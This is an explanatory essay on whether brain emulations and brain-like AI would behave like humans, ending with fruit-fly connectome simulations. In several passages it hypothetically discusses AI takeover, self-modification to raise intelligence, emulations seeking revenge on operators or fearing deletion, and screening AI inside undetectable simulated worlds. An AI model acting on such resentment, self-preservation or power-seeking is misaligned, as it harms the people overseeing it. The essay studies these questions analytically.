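# Can AI systems built from the brain be understood by analogy with human minds?

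## What is a brain-derived AI system, and what would an analogy with human minds claim?

A brain-derived AI system is one whose design comes from a brain. Engineers may copy a brain's structure into software, or borrow its architecture or methods of learning. The most ambitious version is whole brain emulation, popularly called uploading, in which a program reproduces one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain's owner would. The most modest is brain-like AI, which uses principles from neuroscience without copying any particular brain. No one has emulated a human brain, and the chatbots and coding agents in daily use are engineered differently.

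People already know a lot about what frightens humans, how fast they learn, and what they do with power. If a machine worked the way a brain works, some of that knowledge might apply to it. How much applies depends on what the builders copied from the brain.

### Neurons, synapses, plasticity and the connectome

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. When the voltage across its membrane rises far enough, the neuron fires a brief pulse, called a spike, which travels along a thin fibre to other cells. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons of many types, and only a small fraction of them spike at any moment.

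A synapse is a junction where one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that spread more widely and change how whole populations of neurons respond.

Plasticity is lasting change in neurons and synapses. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to their recent history of spikes, and connections also grow and disappear. Learning and long-term memory depend on these changes, so a model with fixed synapses could at best capture a brain at one point in time.

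A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers make one. They fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image the sections with an electron microscope, trace each cell from slice to slice with AI software, and then correct the tracing by hand. Researchers have done this for the adult fruit fly, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. But electron microscopy captures almost nothing about which transmitters and receptors a synapse uses, and those molecules help to set how strong the synapse is. Modellers have to get that information from recordings of living brains or from other ways of labelling tissue, or else guess.

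### From a named person to borrowed principles

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the word "emulation" from computing, where one program can mimic another machine by reproducing its low-level workings. They distinguished it from simulation, and the distinction has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a system has a state *x* that changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and that its outputs *O* depend on its state through a function *g*:

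*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*, *simulates* the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It *emulates* the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f* once the states of the two systems are matched up. A system that gives the right outputs by a different rule does not emulate the first.

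Read strictly, the definition would probably rule out emulating any brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between a copy and its original grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that met this standard would do the sort of thing the original might have done in the same circumstances, but not always exactly what the original would have done.

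Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

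Emulations can vary in fidelity, which is how closely they match the original brain in the respects that matter for behaviour. Nobody knows how much biological detail high fidelity requires. At the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report, most participants guessed that it requires something between a network of spiking neurons with changing synapses and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each part of the cell. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the question as open.

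The emulation of a particular person is at the top of the range. Sandberg and Bostrom call a system an "individual brain emulation" if its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and if it keeps most of the original's memories and skills. They place a "species generic" emulation just below it. This shows the full range of human behaviour and has the full human capacity to learn, but need not match any particular person. Presumably it would have to acquire much of its knowledge after being switched on, as a child does after birth.

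A partial emulation reproduces only some parts or functions of a brain. It might include the visual cortex, for example, but omit the regions that govern hunger or fear. A low-fidelity emulation includes every region but reproduces some or all of them inaccurately. In an article for The Conversation about the routes to machine intelligence in his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought inaccurate copies would probably come before accurate ones, and expected a crude emulation to produce a "distorted human-ish mind".

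Brain-like AI is further removed from any individual. Bostrom calls it "neuromorphic AI" and pictures programmers taking a few computational principles from the brain and adapting them without worrying about the biological details. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the same term and notes that brain-like AI takes more conceptual understanding than emulation, since someone has to work out which principles matter, but less knowledge of detail. Someone building an emulation with a complete parts list and the rules by which the parts interact could, in principle, copy a capacity for affection that nobody understands. A brain-like AI would have only what its builders managed to extract from the brain and chose to include, plus whatever it picked up in training.

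Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for computer chips that work somewhat as neurons do, which causes some confusion. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, computes only when a spike arrives, which saves energy. Such a chip could run software with nothing human about it, and a brain emulation could run on ordinary processors. Here, "brain-like" refers to how an AI's software learns and how its parts fit together.

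### The changing meaning of "conventional AI"

Writers on this subject have usually compared brain-derived systems with an alternative that isn't based on the brain, and their picture of that alternative is now out of date. Eth describes it as AI "programmed from the ground up", with programmers devising the algorithms that produce intelligence, although he adds that people often think of it as an extension of machine learning. Bostrom preferred a mathematical approach that starts from first principles to the neuromorphic route, because it would force programmers to understand what they were building. He hoped they might even prove theorems about how the system would behave as it grew more intelligent. In this picture, the conventional system is readable, like a very long piece of hand-written code, while the brain-derived one is messy and hard to understand.

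The systems that companies built are different. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, observe that nearly all of industry's investment now goes into transformers, a type of neural network, trained on enormous fixed collections of data. Engineers start with a network whose internal numbers, or weights, are random, and a training procedure adjusts those weights until the outputs improve. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished network answers a question. Researchers who want to know those rules must work them out from billions of weights afterwards, and so far they have only partly succeeded. An argument from the 2010s that counts messiness against brain-derived AI therefore compares it with a different kind of AI from the one companies built.

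Conventional AI systems also draw on ideas from the brain. Zador and colleagues trace them to McCulloch and Pitts, who modelled the neuron as a logical gate, to Rosenblatt, who turned that model into a machine that learns, and to studies of the visual cortex that inspired later image-recognition networks. Bostrom listed three things already known about how the brain works: it is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement (from reward), and it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. Today's leading AI systems fit that description fairly well. If borrowing these ideas were enough to make a system brain-like, nearly all AI systems would qualify, and the label would be useless.

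It makes more sense to keep the label "brain-derived" for systems that take much more from neuroscience than this common inheritance. Zador and colleagues suggest many features such systems could borrow: learning that continues throughout a system's use, chemical-style signals that control when and how much it learns, dense feedback between levels of processing, and a starting structure set by something like a genome instead of random weights. The difference between brain-derived and conventional systems is still a matter of degree. Here, a conventional system is one that its makers did not build from brain data, today usually a large neural network trained on text, code and tasks.

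### How far the copying has got

The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this is 0.00007% of the whole brain, and researchers have fully proofread only 104 neurons among the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Images of an entire human brain at similar resolution would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives. Some teams have run networks approaching the human brain in size on large computing clusters, but these were hardware tests that used simplified neurons and did not reproduce any person's actual wiring. Work on small animals is much further along, and models built on the fruit fly's connectome already predict how some of its circuits respond.

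Headlines can suggest more than this, largely because of the phrase "digital twin". IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses it for a re-creation of a single brain that can learn, adapt and respond like the original, in effect an individual emulation. Stanford University instead uses it for an AI model that its team plans to train on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The project's own page, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), gives the aim as a "predictive model of the human brain".

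The data will come from functional MRI, which measures blood oxygenation and flow, and from magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of many neurons acting together. Neither method resolves single neurons across the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues rule out functional MRI as too coarse for emulation. The Stanford twin would be a simulation by their definitions, similar to the diary model but built from scanner recordings instead of a diary, though it may still be very useful to medicine.

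In their research roadmap, Zador and colleagues set goals of a coarse model of the mouse brain within five years, a digital twin of a primate brain in around ten, and a working digital twin of the human brain in twenty. Even a "functional" twin need not reproduce any one person.

### The form of an argument by analogy

Gentner (2025) defines an analogy in *Analogy* as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements. A successful brain emulation would fit this definition unusually well, because its elements would be numbers in a computer's memory instead of cells, but the relations among them would be the same.

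An *argument* by analogy goes a step further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives its form in three lines:

1. Two things, *S* and *T*, are known to be alike in some ways.
2. Besides these likenesses, a feature *Q* is found in *S*.
3. So it is plausible that *Q*, or a close counterpart, belongs to *T* too.

*S* is the source, the familiar case, and *T* is the target, the case in doubt. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might have inhabitants too. This conclusion does not follow with certainty, and more resemblances would not necessarily strengthen it. The philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one, so having a moon supports the case for life on Mars only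 if moons have something to do with life.

Here the source is human beings and the target is a brain-derived system. The shared features are whatever the builders copied, and the inferred feature is one that people are already known to have. Four examples show how much the argument can vary.

The first analogy concerns behaviour. Eth suggests that emulations would be comparatively easy to screen for safety, because psychology and psychiatry already offer ways to diagnose antisocial tendencies. The reasoning is that an emulation would share the neural machinery that produces a person's conduct, so the warning signs of a dangerous person would also be the warning signs of a dangerous emulation. The causal link between the machinery and the warning signs is fairly clear if the copy is good, but it may be missing altogether in a brain-like system that borrowed only the cortex's way of learning.

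For abilities, the analogy would predict that an emulation of a translator could still translate. This prediction seems safe almost by definition, because Sandberg and Bostrom define an individual emulation partly by its keeping most of the original person's skills. A copy that had lost its languages would, to that extent, be a failed emulation. The remaining doubt is about whether anyone can build a system that meets the definition.

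Eth infers that the first brain emulation would be unlikely to take over the world at once, since none of the world's seven billion people had managed to do so. This is one step in his argument for ranking emulation as the safest of three routes to advanced AI. The emulation would be roughly as intelligent as those people, but it would not think at their pace. Eth himself cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might typically think about a thousand times faster than people.

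The last example concerns self-modification. People cannot redesign their own brains to become much cleverer, partly because the brain is so tangled. An emulation would have the same tangled structure, which Eth argues might limit how quickly anyone, including the emulation itself, could raise its intelligence. Yet he also expects emulations to modify themselves more than people can, because software is much easier to alter than living tissue. The analogy does not settle whether this main similarity to humans or this most obvious difference from them would matter more.

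## When does likeness to a human brain justify expecting human-like behaviour?

People rely heavily on their own minds to understand other people's. To guess how a colleague will take bad news, most people imagine getting the news themselves, then adjust for what they know of the colleague, rather than consult a theory of the brain. Whether this method would also work on a brain-derived system depends on why it works on people. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has given an influential explanation, which he used to argue that the method fails for AI in general.

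### Shared machinery

In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argues from genetics that complicated machinery can evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member has nearly all the parts. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, for example, but both have wings. Suppose a complex trait needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. The chance that an individual carries all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024, and natural selection acts only weakly on a trait that works in so few animals.

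Yudkowsky applies this to minds. He cites evidence that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. If other people's brains have almost the same machinery as one's own, one's own brain is a good model of theirs.

The instinct has no built-in limit, because our ancestors never met an intelligent creature that wasn't human and so never needed to switch it off. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places and attend to many events at once. But when they retold stories about God saving someone from drowning, they tended to describe a being who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group made the same mistake, though less often, with matching stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors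 covering every square centimetre of the Earth. Evidently people can know that a machine is unlike a person and still imagine it as one.

Yudkowsky's earlier *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) gives an example. When a man is punched on the nose, his adrenaline rises and his hands form fists before he has thought about it. An AI without that reflex might only conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. To decide to hit back by reasoning alone, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker was aiming at "the AI" rather than, say, its memory chips, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Humans don't need to work this out because evolution gave them an instinct to retaliate. That instinct has many interlocking parts, and Yudkowsky argues that nothing so intricate appears in a program by accident.

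He says the same about selfishness. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so it produced creatures whose goals centre on themselves. A designed mind could lack such goals without its designers having to suppress anything.

An AI might still retaliate if it calculated that doing so would serve some other goal. From the outside, this could look just like anger. The difference would show once retaliation no longer served that goal, because the AI would stop, while angry people often carry on. Someone who predicts an AI's behaviour from human psychology may therefore be right for a while by luck.

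### How much the space of possible minds proves

Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, where a tiny circle contains all humans and a slightly larger circle around it contains all biological life. He suggests that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, and concludes that the size of this space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". Elsewhere he argues that if a design can take up to a trillion bits to specify, there are roughly two to the power of a trillion possible designs, so any claim about all minds has that many chances to be false.

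This is a good argument against claims about all possible minds, but it is much less informative about the next mind somebody builds. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but that is no reason to expect the next novel to be gibberish. Engineers don't pick designs at random either. They mostly modify things that already work, so they explore a small part of the space of possible minds, and a team building an emulation would be aiming directly at the human part of it.

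Yudkowsky's own advice about prediction fits this narrower reading. He notes that civil engineers can predict whether a particular bridge will hold a 30-ton vehicle because they chose a design they understood, though they couldn't do so for an arbitrary structure. By the same reasoning, predictions about an AI should come from knowledge of how that AI works. If its builders copied a brain, some of that knowledge is knowledge about people. The argument then supports expecting a human trait where the builders have reproduced the machinery that causes it, a condition much like Hesse's demand for a causal link. Expecting any other human trait requires a separate reason.

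A faithful emulation meets the condition for most traits. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he grants in the same chapter that a nice human starts out with all the moral complexity that an AI's programmers would have to supply. He also warns that brains are easily upset, and that changing the balance of neurotransmitters can cause serious mental illness. On that view, there is less reason to expect human-like behaviour from an altered emulation than from an unaltered one.

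A partial emulation of a brain justifies expecting human-like behaviour only for traits whose mechanisms lie inside the copied part. A good copy of the visual cortex might well respond to some optical illusions as people do, but there would be no reason to expect it to fear death.

We can't assume that a brain-like AI built without a human trait, such as pride, will give itself that trait once it sees that the trait is useful. Yudkowsky replies to arguments of this kind that a system able to see when an action is useful can simply take the action on those occasions. It has little to gain from an urge that would also operate when the action was harmful. He illustrates the mistake with old magazine covers on which a giant insect from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. Asked why an insect would want her, the illustrator might answer that the insects will discover how soft human skin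 is and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an insect that prefers hard shells has no motive to change its preference.

People can also expect too little human-like behaviour. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against picturing AI as a simple machine out of control, like a runaway lawnmower. For an emulation, this could be the more likely mistake. Someone who knows it is software may expect it to be literal-minded and unemotional, although a good copy of a moody person would be moody.

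### Cannell's case that learning makes the mind

It is harder to know whether to expect human-like behaviour from brain-like AI, because it shares the brain's way of learning and perhaps little else. That likeness could be enough if learning accounts for most of what makes a mind human, as Jacob Cannell argues in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015).

Yudkowsky took much of his picture of human nature from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who describe the mind as a collection of specialised programs, each evolved to solve a particular problem, such as recognising faces or choosing mates. Cannell thinks this view is largely wrong. On his account, the genome supplies a general learning system, a reward system, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits, and people learn nearly everything else. He defines a universal learning machine by its prior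 (its starting assumptions about which models of the world are likely), its initial utility function (which determines what counts as a good outcome) and its learning algorithm.

His best evidence concerns the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In a study from 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge-detecting features typical of visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see, though not as well as with the normal region. Some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in cortex that would otherwise serve vision. Both results are hard to explain if each patch of cortex comes with its own elaborate program.

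A commenter on the essay objected that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, that damage to one of them can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces, and that many mammals can behave in complex ways straight after birth. Cannell answered that damaging a region destroys whatever it has learned, so injuries can't show which of the two theories is right. He explained the newborns' behaviour by saying that small, short-lived species rely more on innate circuits, many of them in the brainstem, because they have less time to learn. This is a fair defence of his view of the cortex, but he also concedes that some important behaviour comes from innate circuits elsewhere in the brain, and the ferret experiment isn't evidence about those.

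Cannell therefore suggests that advanced AI could, by default, end up with a "similar distribution over mindspace" to human minds. He puts culture's share of the adult mind at 99.999%, measured by information, and expects engineers to build advanced AI from similar learning algorithms and train it on much the same data. This reply addresses the weak point in the argument from the size of mind space, because it is a claim about which part of that space engineers will actually reach.

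Cannell concludes that whoever controls the training controls the result. He proposes raising AI systems in simulated worlds that contain no computers, where they can't tell that they are in a simulation, and letting only the designs that behave well move on to more realistic worlds. He set out the plan in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) and argued against his main opponent in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). *A Decade Later* (2025), a post from Vast.ai, the company Cannell runs, presents the intervening progress in AI as having validated his thesis. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is partly fair, since large networks with little built-in knowledge have learned an enormous range of skills from data. That success doesn't settle whether a system that learns human knowledge will also develop human goals.

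### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, is a useful critic because he accepts much of the case. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022), like Cannell, rejects the view that the mind is a set of evolved modules and thinks that much of the brain learns from scratch. But he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that, in this theory, the learning subsystem can learn almost anything, and the steering subsystem determines what it is trained to learn.

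If that is right, engineers could copy the brain's learning methods and combine them with whatever rewards they chose. Two systems with different rewards could then study the same human culture and end up with similar knowledge but very different aims.

Cannell's essay contains most of the support for this objection. He writes of the training data that "in the end it is all that matters", yet his own definition lists the initial utility function as a separate ingredient. He says infants start life with simple built-in tastes and fears, which experience then refines. He also admits that his approach would still need a way to give an AI good values. To produce something like a human mind, he specifies a universal learner in "something like a human body". In a dolphin's body, he says, the same learner would make echolocation its main sense.

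Byrnes adds that even if human drives are copied too, they may produce different behaviour in a machine that operates under different conditions. Those drives have always operated in human bodies, within human cultures and at human speed.

Cannell's argument is therefore more persuasive about concepts and skills than about motives. A brain-like AI raised on human culture would probably learn many of the categories people use, and it might understand jealousy very well. But we would need to know something about its rewards to predict that it would be jealous itself.

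### Mandelbaum's doubts about emulation

Emulation seems to avoid this difficulty by copying the drives along with everything else. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) doubts that it would copy enough. He mainly disputes the idea that reproducing a person's connectome would reproduce their psychology.

A connectome leaves out important features of a nervous system, including neuromodulators, hormones and even the direct electrical connections between neurons. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. In nervous systems in general, they can turn a whole circuit on or off. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the brain's wiring.

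This objection seems decisive against a copy of the wiring alone. It mainly makes emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense harder, since that can include the chemistry. Mandelbaum replies that the hope of copying a mind without first understanding it depends on a manageable amount of data. If a copy had to match the brain molecule for molecule, he thinks the project would be hopeless for a very long time.

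A partly accurate copy of a brain is the worrying case for anyone relying on the human analogy. A team might get the wiring nearly right but the chemistry badly wrong. The resulting system could remember its past and talk sensibly, while the traits people would most want to predict, its fear, aggression or affection, worked in ways no psychiatrist had seen.

Mandelbaum's other doubt concerns consciousness, and he considers three theories of it. According to the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the mind has another thought about it. According to the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many processes at once, such as reasoning and speech. A program could in principle meet either condition. The biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, ties consciousness to the particular physical machinery of brains. If that theory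 is right, a program running on ordinary chips would feel nothing.

One of Block's arguments uses a classic experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. If the experimenter then indicates a row, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four letters in total. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve but could report only a few, which would mean that being conscious of something is more than having it available for use. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory, not that it is true.

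He adds that emulations without feelings might have no desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. On many theories, a creature with no desires can't have beliefs either. Emulations might then be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate.

This last step is doubtful as a prediction about behaviour. Mandelbaum assumes for the sake of argument that mental events are physical events. On that assumption, when a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, her neurons move her arm, and an accurate emulation would reproduce the effects of those neurons on one another and on a simulated arm. It would reach for the glass whether or not it felt thirsty, and whether or not a philosopher would say it had a desire. If it did not reach, the most likely explanation would be that its builders had left out some physical cause, such as the missing chemistry. Whether emulations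 are conscious matters less for predicting what they will do than for deciding how people ought to treat them.

### What each likeness supports

A system can resemble people in some respects and not in others, and each resemblance supports different predictions. In the table, we assume that each system works as its builders intended.

| What may be shared with humans | Whole brain emulation | Partial emulation | Brain-like AI | Conventional system | Predictions that depend on it |
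|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | Yes | In the copied parts | In outline | Only loosely | Typical human errors and limits, such as illusions or a small working memory |
| **Learning rule** | Yes, if the model includes plasticity | Where the model includes plasticity | Roughly, by design | Mostly no | How much practice it needs, what it forgets, how habits form |
| **Innate drives** | Yes, if the model includes the chemistry | Only if the copy includes the regions that supply them | Only if the builders add them | No | Anger when attacked, fear, affection, concern for status |
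| **Upbringing** | Yes, as the original's memories | Perhaps in fragments | Depends on its training | Second-hand, through human text and other data | Language, general knowledge, manners, moral opinions |
| **Body** | A simulated or robotic substitute | Often none | Optional | Usually none | Hunger, tiredness, physical skill, responses to pain |
| **Circumstances** | Largely different | Different | Different | Different | Reactions to threats, ageing, rivals, punishment and power |

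Many predictions draw on more than one row. Consider whether a system will seek revenge if its operators mistreat it. A faithful emulation has the relevant drive and knows what revenge is. A brain-like AI with no social drives might know just as much about revenge from its training but have no inclination towards it. A conventional system might produce vengeful behaviour because human writing is full of it, which would be a reason to study its training data before human anger.

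Predicting how a brain emulation will behave requires considering the body as well as the brain. For example, an emulated person will not get hungry at lunchtime without simulated signals from a stomach. Mandelbaum regards the body as a small obstacle, since a team that could copy an entire brain could presumably supply it with simulated senses and limbs. That may be true of getting the emulation to run, but predicting its behaviour takes more care.

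In the last row, even a perfect emulation differs from the person it came from, because its owners could pause it, copy it or run it much faster than a living brain. Robin Hanson forecasts a society of emulations by keeping human nature roughly fixed and changing these conditions. Ordinary psychology will sometimes apply to the new situation, as when an emulation dislikes working for an employer it can't leave. But no human has had to decide how much to fear deletion when an identical copy, made that morning, will keep running.

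## What have simulations of real nervous systems shown?

Any prediction about an emulated person assumes that copying a brain's structure also copies what the brain does. Researchers can currently test that assumption only in small animals, and much of the best evidence comes from the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. Its brain is roughly the size of a poppy seed, but it lets the fly find food, groom, court and fight. Biologists have complete maps of its wiring, and with a technique called optogenetics they can breed flies in which light switches a chosen type of neuron on or off. They can therefore check a simulation against living flies almost neuron by neuron.

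### How a connectome becomes a simulation

At its simplest, a connectome is a table of numbers. The Transmitter describes the fly's as a matrix with about 139,000 rows and columns, one for each neuron, in which most entries are zero because most pairs of neurons aren't connected. To turn the table into a simulation, modellers have to add a rule for how a neuron responds to its inputs.

The usual choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. Its voltage rises when excitatory signals arrive and leaks back towards a resting level when they stop. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and starts again from rest. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied this rule to nearly the whole fly brain, using two equations for each neuron:

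d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*,  d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage and *V* is its resting level, −52 millivolts (mV). The quantity *g* is the push the neuron is getting from other neurons. *T*, which is 20 milliseconds, sets how sluggishly the voltage follows that push, and *τ*, which is 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the push fades. The neuron spikes when *v* reaches −45 mV. After a short delay, its spike changes *g* in each neuron it connects to by an amount *w*:

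*w* = ± *W* × (number of synapses)

The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Software predicts which from how the neuron's synapses look under an electron microscope. The model sets *W*, the strength of a single synapse, to 0.275 mV for every synapse in the brain. The team fitted only this number, choosing it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive one feeding muscle's motor neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. Everything else came from the connectome, the software's predictions or earlier research.

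If neuron A has 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron C, one spike from A raises C's *g* by 27.5 mV. But *g* decays before the voltage can catch up with it, so C's voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, less than the 7 mV it needs to reach threshold, and then falls back. If neuron B, also with 100 excitatory synapses onto C, spikes at the same moment as A, their combined effect would be about 8.7 mV, which is enough to make C fire. If an inhibitory neuron with 50 synapses onto C spikes at that moment too, the peak falls to about 6.5 mV and C does not fire. The simulation calculates these effects for 127,400 neurons at once.

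The model treats all neurons as identical apart from their connections and ignores their shapes. It omits neuromodulation and direct electrical connections between neurons, and its neurons fire only when stimulated. The strengths of its synapses never change, so it cannot learn.

### What wiring alone predicted

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and this made MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, fire. That result means little by itself, because the team had set *W* to make MN9 fire. As a better test, they randomly shuffled the connection strengths among the neurons. MN9 fired in every simulation that used the real connectome but in only one of the 100 that used shuffled ones.

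The most impressive results are predictions that surprised biologists. For example, the model predicted that Ir94e taste neurons suppress feeding, although researchers had suggested that they help attract flies to mildly salty food. When these neurons were switched on in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar. The model also predicted that bitter-sensing neurons would stop a fly from responding to strong sugar but Ir94e neurons would not. Experiments in flies confirmed this too.

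Another test used grooming, which flies do when something disturbs their antennae. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly activated the grooming neuron, apparently because the second also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. Someone counting only the direct synapses would probably have expected both groups to activate it. Recordings from flies showed the same difference between the groups, but the team has not yet confirmed the explanation.

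In this study, 91% of the 164 model predictions that the team could check by experiment were correct. Nearly all of them were about whether particular neurons respond to, drive or are needed for feeding or grooming. People often cite the study as showing that the model is 91% accurate, but the figure doesn't mean that the model reproduces 91% of what a fly does.

Most of the 164 predictions came from one experiment. The team switched on 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and recorded whether flies extended the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%, but because most of the types did not cause extension, always predicting "no" would have scored 87%. It is fairer to say that the model found 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with one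 false alarm. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this experiment was 84%.

The model did badly with some inhibitory neurons, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect. It also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to work by releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. Some of the model's successes depend on the team's assumption that the chemical glutamate always inhibits neurons, though in flies it can also excite them. When the team assumed the opposite, the model no longer predicted that Ir94e or bitter-sensing neurons suppress feeding.

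The connectome came from one female fly and the experiments used others, which matters for emulating people. The model predicted what flies in general do. No one asked whether it retained anything the original fly had learned, and it would be surprising if it did, because its synapses were uniform.

### Training the missing numbers

Modellers can have a computer search for neuron properties that let the circuit do its job, instead of giving every neuron the same properties. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to the circuits that flies use to see motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. The connectome specified which neurons connect to which and with how many synapses, leaving 734 unknown numbers, such as how fast each type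 of neuron responds. The team found values for these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, with the methods engineers use for conventional AI. They used no recordings of fly neurons in training.

They then compared the trained networks with recordings from 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types whose preference for light or dark was already known, the best networks, taken together, predicted it correctly. They also correctly identified the T4 and T5 families of neurons as motion detectors. Both the wiring and the training contributed. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted light and dark preferences well, but they did poorly on the direction of motion. Trained networks that knew only which *types* of cell connect to one another made poor predictions overall.

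The team trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task, but the trained networks did not all work the same way. In a real fly, the neuron T4c responds to upward movement. In some of the networks it did too, but in others it responded more to downward movement, and in a third group it had no preferred direction. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than half a percent. A network can evidently have the fly's wiring and perform the task almost as well as the others, yet still work differently inside from the real fly.

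A little extra data can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Choosing only the networks in which T4c behaved correctly was enough to select the right behaviour in two of the cell types that feed into it. The team also tested how well they could reconstruct a network's activity from its wiring, using artificial networks whose workings they already knew. When only 10% of possible connections existed, the reconstructed activity correlated with the true activity at 0.85, but at 80% the correlation fell to 0.38. With rough estimates of each connection's strength, it stayed above 0.9. The poor molecular detail in electron microscope images is therefore a serious handicap, since molecules help determine the strength of a synapse.

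### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, said it had "uploaded" the brain of a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust from its antennae, then walking on and eating. Activity in a simulated brain appears beside it. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company combined existing models: the brain model by Shiu and colleagues, the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints. Shiu now works at Eon.

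The system runs in a loop. Events in the virtual world stimulate sensory neurons in the brain model, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and software turns the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the body. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses. The simulated brain controls only part of what happens in the video, though a viewer could easily assume it controls everything.

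| Part of the behaviour | What came from the connectome | What Eon added or left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensing sugar and dust** | How activity spreads from the sensory neurons through the brain | Hand-chosen rules for how strongly an event stimulates those neurons |
| **Seeing** | The wiring of the motion-vision model | The trained values in that model; vision has little effect on what the fly does |
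| **Choosing what to do** | Activity in a handful of neurons linked to turning, walking, grooming and feeding | Hand-chosen rules that convert this activity into commands |
| **Moving the legs** | Nothing directly | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| **Learning, hunger and hormones** | Nothing | Largely missing |

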